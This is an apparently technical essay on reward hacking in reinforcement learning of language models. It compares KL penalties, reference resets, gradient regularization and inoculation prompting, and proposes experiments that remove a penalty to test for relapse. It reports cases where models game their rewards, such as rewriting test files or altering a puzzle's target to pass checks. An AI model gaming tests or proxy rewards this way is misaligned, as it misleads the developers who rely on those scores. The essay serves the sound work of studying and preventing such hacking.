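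Within each round, the gradient of the expected proxy reward became large after the reset, and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank and the policy's optimum became flatter, meaning that small random changes to the policy's parameters lowered the proxy reward less. The reward model also became better at predicting which of two responses the gold model would prefer. Rounds with more steps gave better results, which fits the idea that the steps after the reward levels off matter. But these quantities changed together, so the measurements do not establish that flatness caused the improvement.

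### A possible error in the penalty

Another possible explanation for the advantage of resets is that they changed the calculated optimum. Ackermann and colleagues put the standard KL estimate from the training library TRL in the loss. If this was k3, as is normal for GRPO, the program applied the KL distance with the two policies swapped, and resets do change the calculated optimum for that penalty.

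In the three-response example with k3 in the loss, five converged rounds at β = 3.93 end with the exploit at 16% and a true reward of 0.09. One round at a fifth of that β ends with the exploit at 58% and a true reward of −0.50. After three of the five rounds, the true reward is 0.13, which is higher than any single round achieves. Several short moves, each from a fresh reference, come closer to the intended optimum than one long move because the two directions of KL distance are nearly equal when the policies are close together.

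The same pattern appears at equal KL distance. After three rounds, the policy is 0.10 nats from the original model. A single round at β = 2 ends 0.09 nats away, but its true reward is only 0.09. So resets could have beaten every fixed β in the summarization experiment partly by correcting an error in the penalty. Repeating the comparison with k1 in the reward would separate this effect from the effect of changing the path. The existing experiment shows that resets improved this implementation of the KL penalty, but not why.

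### Gradient regularization

Gradient regularization acts on the path more directly. Let J(θ) be the expected proxy reward of a policy with parameters θ, and let g be its gradient, the direction in which J rises fastest. The objective becomes

F(θ) = J(θ) − γ · ‖g(θ)‖²,

where ‖g‖² is the squared length of the gradient and γ ≥ 0 is the weight. The term charges for steepness, so it favours policies whose expected reward changes little when the parameters change.

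The gradient of F is g − 2γHg, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so the program estimates Hg from two gradients. It computes g at the current parameters, moves a small distance ε along g, computes the gradient again and divides the change in the gradient by ε. Then it restores the parameters and updates them using the estimated gradient of F. Ackermann and colleagues used ε = 0.001 and the same sampled responses for both gradients, so each step took only slightly longer. In their experiments on MATH, a set of competition problems, generating the responses took 7.4 seconds per step, and the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60.

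The new objective has exactly the same global maxima as the old one. Suppose θ\* maximizes J over all parameters. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at a maximum, so the penalty is zero there and F(θ\*) = J(θ\*). For any other θ,

F(θ) ≤ J(θ) ≤ J(θ\*) = F(θ\*),

because the penalty can only lower the objective. So θ\* also maximizes F. Conversely, if some θ′ maximizes F, then F(θ′) = J(θ\*). Since J(θ′) is at least F(θ′) and at most J(θ\*), θ′ must maximize J as well.

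If the best policy under the proxy reward is a hack, it therefore stays the best policy at every γ. A softmax policy only approaches a probability of 1, but the gradient also vanishes in that limit, so the best attainable value is the same. The term doesn't distinguish between global maxima, since it is zero at all of them. It can help only by changing the path training takes, which determines whether training stops at a local maximum or reaches a global one, and which global maximum it reaches.

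The proof applies to the exact term, but an implementation estimates the gradients from sampled responses. These estimates can be nonzero at a maximum if the policy cannot put all its probability on the top-scoring responses, and squaring them then adds a penalty for noise. In a single-seed comparison on the summarization task, drawing fresh responses for the second gradient did worse than reusing the same ones at three of the four values of γ. The method's practical success may therefore depend partly on features of the implementation that are not in the formula.

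### Delay and a lasting change of path

A policy with one parameter shows that gradient regularization can either delay an exploit or stop it for good. Suppose there are two responses, an exploit with a proxy reward of 1 and an honest answer with 0. The policy gives the exploit with probability p = σ(θ). Then J = p, the gradient is g = p(1 − p), and the second derivative is h = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). Training moves θ at the rate

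g · (1 − 2γh).

Without the term, the exploit's probability always rises. With the term, progress slows where h is positive, that is, where the slope is getting steeper. If h exceeds 1/(2γ), the policy moves backwards. The largest value of h is about 0.096, at p ≈ 0.21, so this happens only when γ is above about 5.2. The table gives the exploit's final probability:

| Exploit's probability at the start | γ = 0 | γ = 4 | γ = 10 |
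|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At γ = 4, the term only delays hacking. A run that starts at 1% reaches 50% at time 160 instead of 108. At γ = 10, the same run stops at 6%, although the exploit is still the global maximum, because the regularized objective now has a local maximum there. A policy can reach this local maximum from any start below about 40%, but a policy that starts higher goes on to hack completely.

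The calculation is the same if the higher-scoring response is correct and the other is wrong, so with γ = 10, training would hold the probability of the correct answer at 6%. The term therefore protects true reward only if training must cross steeper slopes to reach exploits than to reach real improvements.

### Are flat optima more accurate?

Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacks tend to be steep. If a policy sits at a flat optimum, small changes to its parameters barely reduce the proxy reward. Under their assumptions, small changes to its responses then have little effect on the proxy reward either. They also assume that similar responses have similar true rewards, so if the proxy gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, at least one of the scores must be wrong, as when a judge raises its score because of some extra brackets.

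They make the last step precise with the loss used to train reward models, which is low when the model predicts preferences well. Let δ be the greatest distance at which two responses count as similar, and L the most that true reward can change per unit of distance. Call a pair sharp if its responses are within δ of each other but their proxy scores differ by more than K, where K > Lδ. If the policy produces sharp pairs with probability P, the proxy's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

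2 · [σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² · P.

For example, with K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the excess loss is at least 0.013. The bound shows that sharp pairs imply errors, but it doesn't show that flatness implies accuracy, because when P is zero it only requires the excess loss to be at least zero, which is always true.

The theorem that links flat parameters to similar scores assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, while a language model chooses discrete tokens. It is also unclear how to measure the distance between two responses. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, so an accurate proxy has to be sharp there. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also warn that gradient regularization could cause reward hacking if the proxy has maxima that are flat but wrong. Moya and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a verifier accepts every response,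 so the gradient is zero everywhere and the term does nothing, however many answers are wrong. Gradient regularization also did not stop hacks from growing in their simulation with a neural policy and a less extreme verifier.

Some measurements in language models support the link. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on summarization, strong gradient regularization reduced the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses below its initial value. They did not see this with a KL penalty or with resets. When they trained against a judge model, the gradient grew as hacking began. Whether exploits are steep depends on the proxy, and these experiments cover only a few proxies.

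### Training against a judge

The clearest results come from the GSM8K experiment in which an unregularized policy collapsed to 1.9% accuracy. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Ackermann and colleagues repeated the runs with a rule-based check. The table gives accuracy on test problems for both sizes of policy:

| Training | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge | 0.5B, rule-based | 1.5B, rule-based |
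|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No term | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

With the judge, gradient regularization doubled the smaller model's accuracy and kept the larger one from collapsing. It also added 3 to 4 points with the rule-based check, so a little of its benefit may come from better optimization in general. The gains with the judge are much larger, which suggests that the term kept the policies away from the judge's errors. But it didn't remove those errors. Both models still did worse than with the rule-based check, by 15 and 8 points.

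The 0.5B figures are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of up to 4 points. The paper gives no spread for the larger model. The comparison with the KL penalty is also less reliable than it appears in the table. The experimenters took β = 0.05 and γ = 0.001 from earlier experiments without tuning them for this task. They tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and for the unregularized run, and the higher rate worked better for gradient regularization. The KL run used the lower rate, so a better-tuned KL penalty might have narrowed the gap.

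The table compares policies after training, which is a more serious problem for the question of delay. The proper baseline is the unregularized policy at its early peak. The final scores show that gradient regularization prevented the collapse over this length of training. They don't show how much it improved on stopping the unregularized run at its peak, or whether the regularized policy would have collapsed later.

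### What early stopping can and cannot rule out

The AlpacaFarm experiments do include that baseline, since the plain runs also stopped early. Policies trained with gradient regularization won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of comparisons at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, 6 to 15 points more than the plain runs. Policies trained with resets won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2%, about the same as those trained with the KL penalty at the two smaller sizes and worse at the largest.

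Such a lead over early-stopped plain runs is good evidence that gradient regularization did more than delay hacking. Tuning doesn't easily explain its advantage over the KL penalty, since the experimenters tried more values of β than of γ at every size. In three repetitions of the whole 1.5B experiment, gradient regularization found its best policy in 9 to 22 minutes, compared with 20 to 41 minutes for the KL penalty, and its win rate was 2 to 3 points higher each time. A term that merely slowed training would have taken longer to reach the same peak.

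A run that stops at its peak provides no evidence about what happens afterwards. The runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, and a policy that was still improving when training stopped might have found an exploit at step 3,000. GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the preferences and judged the final answers, so the win rates don't reflect any fault that this model doesn't penalize.

The records for MATH, where a rule-based check scored correctness, are longer. At step 250, accuracy on the hardest fifth of problems was 15.4% for the regularized run and 15.2% for the plain run. By step 1,000, the regularized run had improved to 16.2% and the plain run had fallen to 14.3%. Ackermann and colleagues regard the plain run's concentration on easy problems as a kind of reward hacking. The rewards included small formatting bonuses but no judge that the policy could exploit. So although the two runs diverged after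 a similar start, we can infer little from them about how long the regularizer would hold back a strong exploit.

### Starting from a policy that already hacks

An experimenter can train for much longer and vary the starting policy to distinguish a lasting change of path from a delay. If the unregularized run begins to hack at step 500, the regularized run should continue for several thousand steps, with a learning rate that does not shrink towards zero. The test could still miss a delay if the term postpones hacking for longer than the experimenter is able to train.

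A start from a hacking policy adds different information. The experimenter lets a plain run learn the exploit, saves the policy, switches the term on and continues training against the same proxy. The term stays on throughout. Together with the long run from an honest policy, there are three main outcomes:

| Effect of the term | Long run from an honest policy | Long run from a hacking policy |
|---|---|---|
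| Delay | Hacks eventually | Continues to hack |
| Changed path | Stays mostly honest | Continues to hack |
| Better optimum | Stays mostly honest | Returns to honest answers |

In the middle row, the same objective has two stable endpoints, and where the policy starts determines which one it reaches. If the term has made an honest policy the optimum, training should move towards it from either side.

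The hacking policy must still give honest answers often enough for training to reinforce them. If it gives one in 10,000 responses, and the program samples eight responses per prompt, only about one prompt in 1,250 yields an honest answer. On the other prompts, every response is a hack, and if they all earn the same score, their GRPO advantages are zero. The policy could therefore keep hacking even if the regularizer had changed the optimum. It is better to save several checkpoints from the plain run, for example with hack rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, and start a regularized run from each.

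Intermediate starts can also locate the boundary between the two endpoints. In the one-parameter example with γ = 10, a policy that starts out hacking 30% of the time falls back to 6%, while one that starts at 50% rises to 100%. An experimenter who tried only the first start would wrongly conclude that the term had changed the optimum. In a real run, sampling noise can push the policy over such a boundary, which turns a lasting change of path into a long, unpredictable delay. Estimating how often that happens requires several seeds per start. The experiment should also use several honest starting models, since training may avoid the exploit from one and find it from another.

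With a KL penalty, the experimenter should keep the original model as the reference in every run. If the hacking policy becomes the reference, the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the exploit. Resetting the reference after hacking has begun causes this problem because it copies the exploit into the new reference. Long runs are especially important with resets because the calculated optimum moves with every round. After 50 rounds at β = 0.3, or 10,000 steps at the interval used for summarization, it is the optimum for β = 0.006. A run with a fixed β and no resets can settle, but resets keep weakening the penalty's limit on the total distance from the original model for as long as training continues.

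## Removing the term and continuing training

In this experiment, the experimenter trains a policy with the regularizer, then switches it off and continues training against the same proxy reward. The result shows how close the policy was to the exploit when the regularizer was removed, and whether the gains in true reward depend on keeping it. The reverse experiment, which adds the regularizer to a policy that already hacks, shows whether training can return the policy to honest answers.

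### Branching from one checkpoint

The experimenter trains with the term until the true reward levels off, then saves the policy. One run continues from this checkpoint without the term, and another continues with it. A third run starts from the reference policy and trains without the term throughout.

The control run with the term still on is necessary because hacking can return without any change to the objective. If hacking returns in both branches, removing the term did not cause it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes runs in which hacking gave way to legitimate solutions and later came back. On easier problems, one of two models never went back to hacking. When the experimenters capped the number of correct responses that could contribute to each update, tighter caps brought hacking back sooner in both models.

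The two branches should load the same optimizer state. Adam sets each parameter's step size using a running average of past squared gradients, which at common settings covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, so the term can affect training for some time after it is removed. The learning rate should again stay constant. With GRPO, removing a corrective term can also change the standard deviation of the group's scores, and therefore the size of every update. The experimenter should record each branch's KL distance from the checkpoint as well as the number of steps.

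In each run, the experimenter measures the hack rate and true reward on held-out prompts. The main results are whether hacking appears, how soon, and how much of the pre-branch gain in true reward remains. Some runs may end without a relapse into hacking. Averaging the relapse time over only the other runs would make relapse look faster than it is, so it is better to report the share of runs that have relapsed by each step.

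Removing the term and continuing training differs from annealing, which lowers the term's weight gradually during training. It also differs from removing something only when people use the model, since the parameters then stay fixed. That test shows how the trained model behaves in a new context, but not what further training would do to it. A penalty on the reward is always absent during use, because no one computes a reward then.

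### How long a relapse takes

In the three-response example, one can calculate the relapse time exactly. Training follows the natural gradient, as before, and the exploit's proxy reward is 1 higher than the good response's. Without a term, the log of the exploit's odds against the good response therefore rises by 1 per unit of time. Counting a relapse as the moment when the two become equally likely, the time it takes is

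relapse time = log[π(good) / π(exploit)],

with both probabilities taken from the policy at the branch. For a different lead in proxy reward, one divides by that lead.

A fresh run starts with odds of ten to one in favour of the good response, so the exploit takes log 10, or 2.30, units of training to become equally likely. After a policy has converged under a KL penalty with β = 0.78, close to the best value in this example, removing the penalty leaves only 1.02 units to go. The converged policy is identical to the unpenalized run's policy at time 1.28, and it follows the rest of that run once the penalty is gone. A policy trained for 10 units with λ = 2 subtracted from the exploit's score takes 12.3 units after the removal, because the good response gained on the exploit throughout those 10 units.

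The relapse time also depends on how long the policy trained with the term:

| Term | Removed after 2 units | After 10 units | After 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.78 | 1.29 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Correction, λ = 0.9 | 2.10 | 1.30 | Already hacking |
| Correction, λ = 1.1 | 2.50 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Correction, λ = 2 | 4.30 | 12.3 | 52.3 |

All these policies relapse if training continues long enough, including those whose correction had made the good response the optimum. A correction of λ = 2 changes the optimum only while it is in the objective. Once the experimenter removes it, the exploit is again the highest-scoring response, and training moves the policy towards it. A relapse therefore does not prove that the term merely delayed hacking.

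The same is true of a term that changed the path of training. In the one-parameter example of gradient regularization, the policy that stopped with the exploit at 6% would need about 21 units to reach 50% once the term was removed, while a fresh run would need 108.

The relapse time measures the policy's position when the term is removed, so removing the term at several checkpoints shows whether the policy was moving toward the exploit or away from it. With λ = 0.9, the relapse time shrinks as the first phase gets longer because the policy is still approaching the exploit, while with λ = 1.1 it grows because the policy is moving away. After a first phase of 2 units, the relapse times are 2.10 and 2.50, which would be hard to tell apart in a noisy experiment. After 10 units, the relapse time for λ = 1.1 is more than twice that for λ = 0.9.

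A relapse time close to that of a fresh run can also mean that the policy has learned very little. With β = 10, the converged policy takes 2.20 units to relapse because it has barely moved from the reference. True reward distinguishes this case from a useful correction and shows how long the gains last. After the KL penalty of 0.78 ends, the true reward falls from 0.167 to zero within 1.02 units. Ten units after the λ = 2 correction ends, the true reward is still 0.82.

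### Why annealing can hide a relapse

Suppose the experimenter keeps λ at 2 for 10 units, then lowers it steadily to zero over the next 20. The odds of the exploit relative to the good response keep falling until λ reaches 1, then rise. By the time λ reaches zero, they are back to where they were when λ began to fall, and the exploit needs another 12.3 units to become as likely as the good response. A run that ended when λ reached zero would show almost no hacking, although the objective had favoured the exploit for the last 10 units. The weight at which hacking becomes visible can therefore be much lower than the weight at which the optimum changed.

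In this model, slowly annealing a KL penalty keeps the policy near the optimum for the current β, and training passes through the same policies as an unpenalized run, but later.

Developers sometimes lower β and the learning rate together. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) recommends making β proportional to the learning rate, because a fixed β eventually holds the policy where the reward and the penalty balance. But as β and the learning rate approach zero, the updates become too small to show what the policy would do without the penalty. To test removal, the experimenter has to keep training after β reaches zero, at a learning rate high enough to change the policy.

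### When hacking does not return

A real run may take much longer to return to the exploit than the calculation predicts, because it can reinforce only the responses it samples. After 10 units with λ = 2, the exploit appears about once in 220,000 responses, so a run that samples 512 responses per step would draw it about once every 430 steps. After 50 units, its probability is about 2 × 10⁻²³, too low for any practical run to sample it. The exploit would then seem to be permanently gone, although it would still have the highest proxy reward.

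*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) shows how much the starting probability can matter. In its task, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit the problem file and the test file, so it can either solve the puzzle or tamper with one of the files. The proxy reward depends on passing the test, and a separate calculation checks whether the answer solves the original puzzle.

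Six of eight instruction-tuned models did not learn to hack when trained directly with reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 15,599 example solutions before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including hacks, which made up about 1.2% of the set. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked at first, but several began to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended with a hack rate of 96%, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

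A low hack rate at the branch is therefore a poor predictor of how soon a policy will relapse. To find out whether the exploit is merely too rare to sample, the experimenter can fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint on a small set of examples that includes some hacks, then continue training without the term. A second copy should receive the same number of examples, all honest. Khalifa and colleagues similarly kept the set at 2,000 examples and replaced honest solutions with hacks to make up 5%, 10% or 20% of it. Hacking generally began later at 5% than at the higher shares. In Llama-3.2-3B, all three shares led to a hack rate of about 80%, so the number of hacks mainly affected the timing. In two Qwen models, the 5% set also led to a lower final rate.

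Fine-tuning after safety training can add hacks in the same way. It usually changes the data and the objective as well as removing the penalty, so if the model later relapses, we can't tell which change caused it.

The exploit that returns may also differ from the one the term suppressed. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test, whereas a smaller Qwen model trained only by reinforcement learning changed the target number in the problem. A detector for one of these hacks would miss the other, but comparing proxy and true reward would catch both.

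Hacking might also not return if an accept-or-reject verifier scores both the exploit and the good response 1, because neither then gains on the other after the term is removed. Suppose a correction of 0.5 acts for 10 units and raises the odds of the good response over the exploit from 10:1 to about 1,480:1. In the idealized model, the odds stay there however long training continues without the correction, so the temporary penalty has a permanent benefit. In a real run, small formatting bonuses or parameters shared between prompts could still shift the odds.

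### Experiments that switched off a KL penalty

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have removed a reward-hacking penalty midway through training and tracked the hack rate alongside both controls. The closest experiments change the KL penalty and measure ordinary performance.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares two branches from the same checkpoint of a math model, one with β = 0.001 in the second stage of training and one with no KL penalty. In the penalized branch, the KL distance fell rapidly towards zero, and performance on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, hardly improved. The developers therefore set β to zero in every stage for their released models. The fall in KL distance means that the checkpoint was farther from the reference than the penalty would allow in that stage, so the comparison tests pulling a policy back toward the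 reference as much as releasing it. Higher scores on math problems also do not show whether an exploit became more common.

*ReToolSQL* (2026) tested annealing in a model that writes database queries. The experimenters set β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. This schedule improved accuracy by about 2% over a run with no penalty. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with the schedule and to 0.10 without it. The penalized run continued to improve past step 100, after the penalty had ended, which suggests that an early penalty can have a lasting effect on the path of training. But there was no run at constant β, so the comparison can't show whether the annealing itself helped.

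*KairosVL* (2026) compared training a time-series reasoning model with a KL penalty in both rounds, in neither round, and in the first round only. Using the penalty only in the first round led to the best downstream performance. These results make temporary KL penalties look useful, but neither paper measured hacking in its comparison. Ackermann and colleagues compared reference resets with a β/i schedule, which provides some evidence about true reward because a gold model scored it, but the schedule never reduced the penalty to zero.

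Penalties on particular behaviours would make a better test. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to inspect responses during training and write penalties for bad patterns that the reward model seemed to encourage. A judge then applied the penalties to every response. Without them, these patterns spread to most responses in clinical counselling and creative writing, and performance on external benchmarks eventually declined. The runs without and with penalties serve as the fresh run and the run that keeps the term. An experimenter could add the missing branch by removing one penalty at a checkpoint, keeping the others fixed, and tracking how quickly the penalised pattern returned.

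### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting removes an instruction when the model is used, rather than a penalty during training. Developers add a sentence to the training prompts that asks for the undesired behaviour, such as special-casing a test, and leave it out after training. They hope the model will associate the behaviour with the instruction and behave normally without it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the method as moving the triggers for bad behaviour outside the ordinary range of prompts.

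*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this with supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen 2 on coding solutions that all hacked the tests. At test time, models trained with the instruction hacked less and wrote more correct solutions than models trained without it. Four instructions unrelated to hacking worked much less well, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

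The evidence for inoculation prompting is weaker in reinforcement learning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a finding by Wong and colleagues that the method gives only partial protection against reward hacking there. It also reports that Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Work by Riché and Warncke, cited in the same paper, attributes part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt, since a model may connect what it learns to whatever text is always present. Another cited study found that statements resembling an inoculation prompt can trigger misbehaviour even when they mean the opposite. Tests that remove the exact instruction should therefore also include similar wording that users might write.

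Good behaviour without the instruction would not show that training could safely continue without it. The proxy still rewards the hack, and the policy can already produce it. Further training on ordinary prompts would only need to extend the hack to those prompts, so the policy might relapse quickly.

### Estimating the effect of a weaker KL penalty without retraining

Removing a KL penalty sends β to zero. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show how to approximate the policy at other values of β by combining the reference policy with a single trained policy. The formula for the KL-penalized optimum implies that π_β(y)/π_ref(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)/β). Raising this ratio to the power m multiplies the exponent by m, so

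π_(β/m)(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π_β(y)/π_ref(y)]^m.

This calculation does not require the reward model. Setting m = 0 gives the reference policy, m = 1 gives the trained policy, and m above 1 approximates a weaker penalty. In the three-response example, applying m = 2 to the optimum for β = 1 gives 41% ordinary, 34% good and 25% exploit, which is exactly the optimum for β = 0.5.

In the idealized model, this also predicts the course of a removal run. In a run that starts from the optimum for β = 0.78, the exploit becomes as common as the good response at m ≈ 1.8, which the run reaches after 1.02 units.

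There are too many possible responses to apply the formula to each one, so the method works one token at a time. At each position, both models compute logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token. The program adds m times the trained model's logits to (1 − m) times the reference model's and samples from the result. Running two models doubles the time and memory of generation.

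Liu and colleagues compared the method with retraining on summarizing Reddit posts. Starting from a model trained at β = 0.1, they approximated values from 0.2 down to 0.01, and a PaLM 2 model judged summaries for 1,000 posts. The results generally agreed with those of models retrained at each value, and both showed that the original penalty had been too strong. The method broke down at extreme settings. In a task that asked for arguments rewritten in natural prose, the model at m = 5 copied the arguments word for word and began to produce incoherent text.

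The approximation can also underestimate hacking. Suppose the reference policy picks A or B as the first token with equal probability. Responses that start with A always earn a proxy reward of 1. Of those that start with B, 10% are an exploit that earns 3, and the rest earn 0. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces the exploit 36% of the time. At β = 1/3, this rises to 97%, but the token-by-token method with m = 3 gives only 55%. The method falls short because the model trained at β = 1 chooses B only 52% of the time, and the method amplifies that slight preference without accounting for how much more the exploit is worth at the lower β.

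The method changes only the KL coefficient. If a policy was trained with a corrective term, its ratio to the reference already includes the correction, so a higher m amplifies the correction along with everything else. To find out what happens without the term, the experimenter still has to remove it and continue training.
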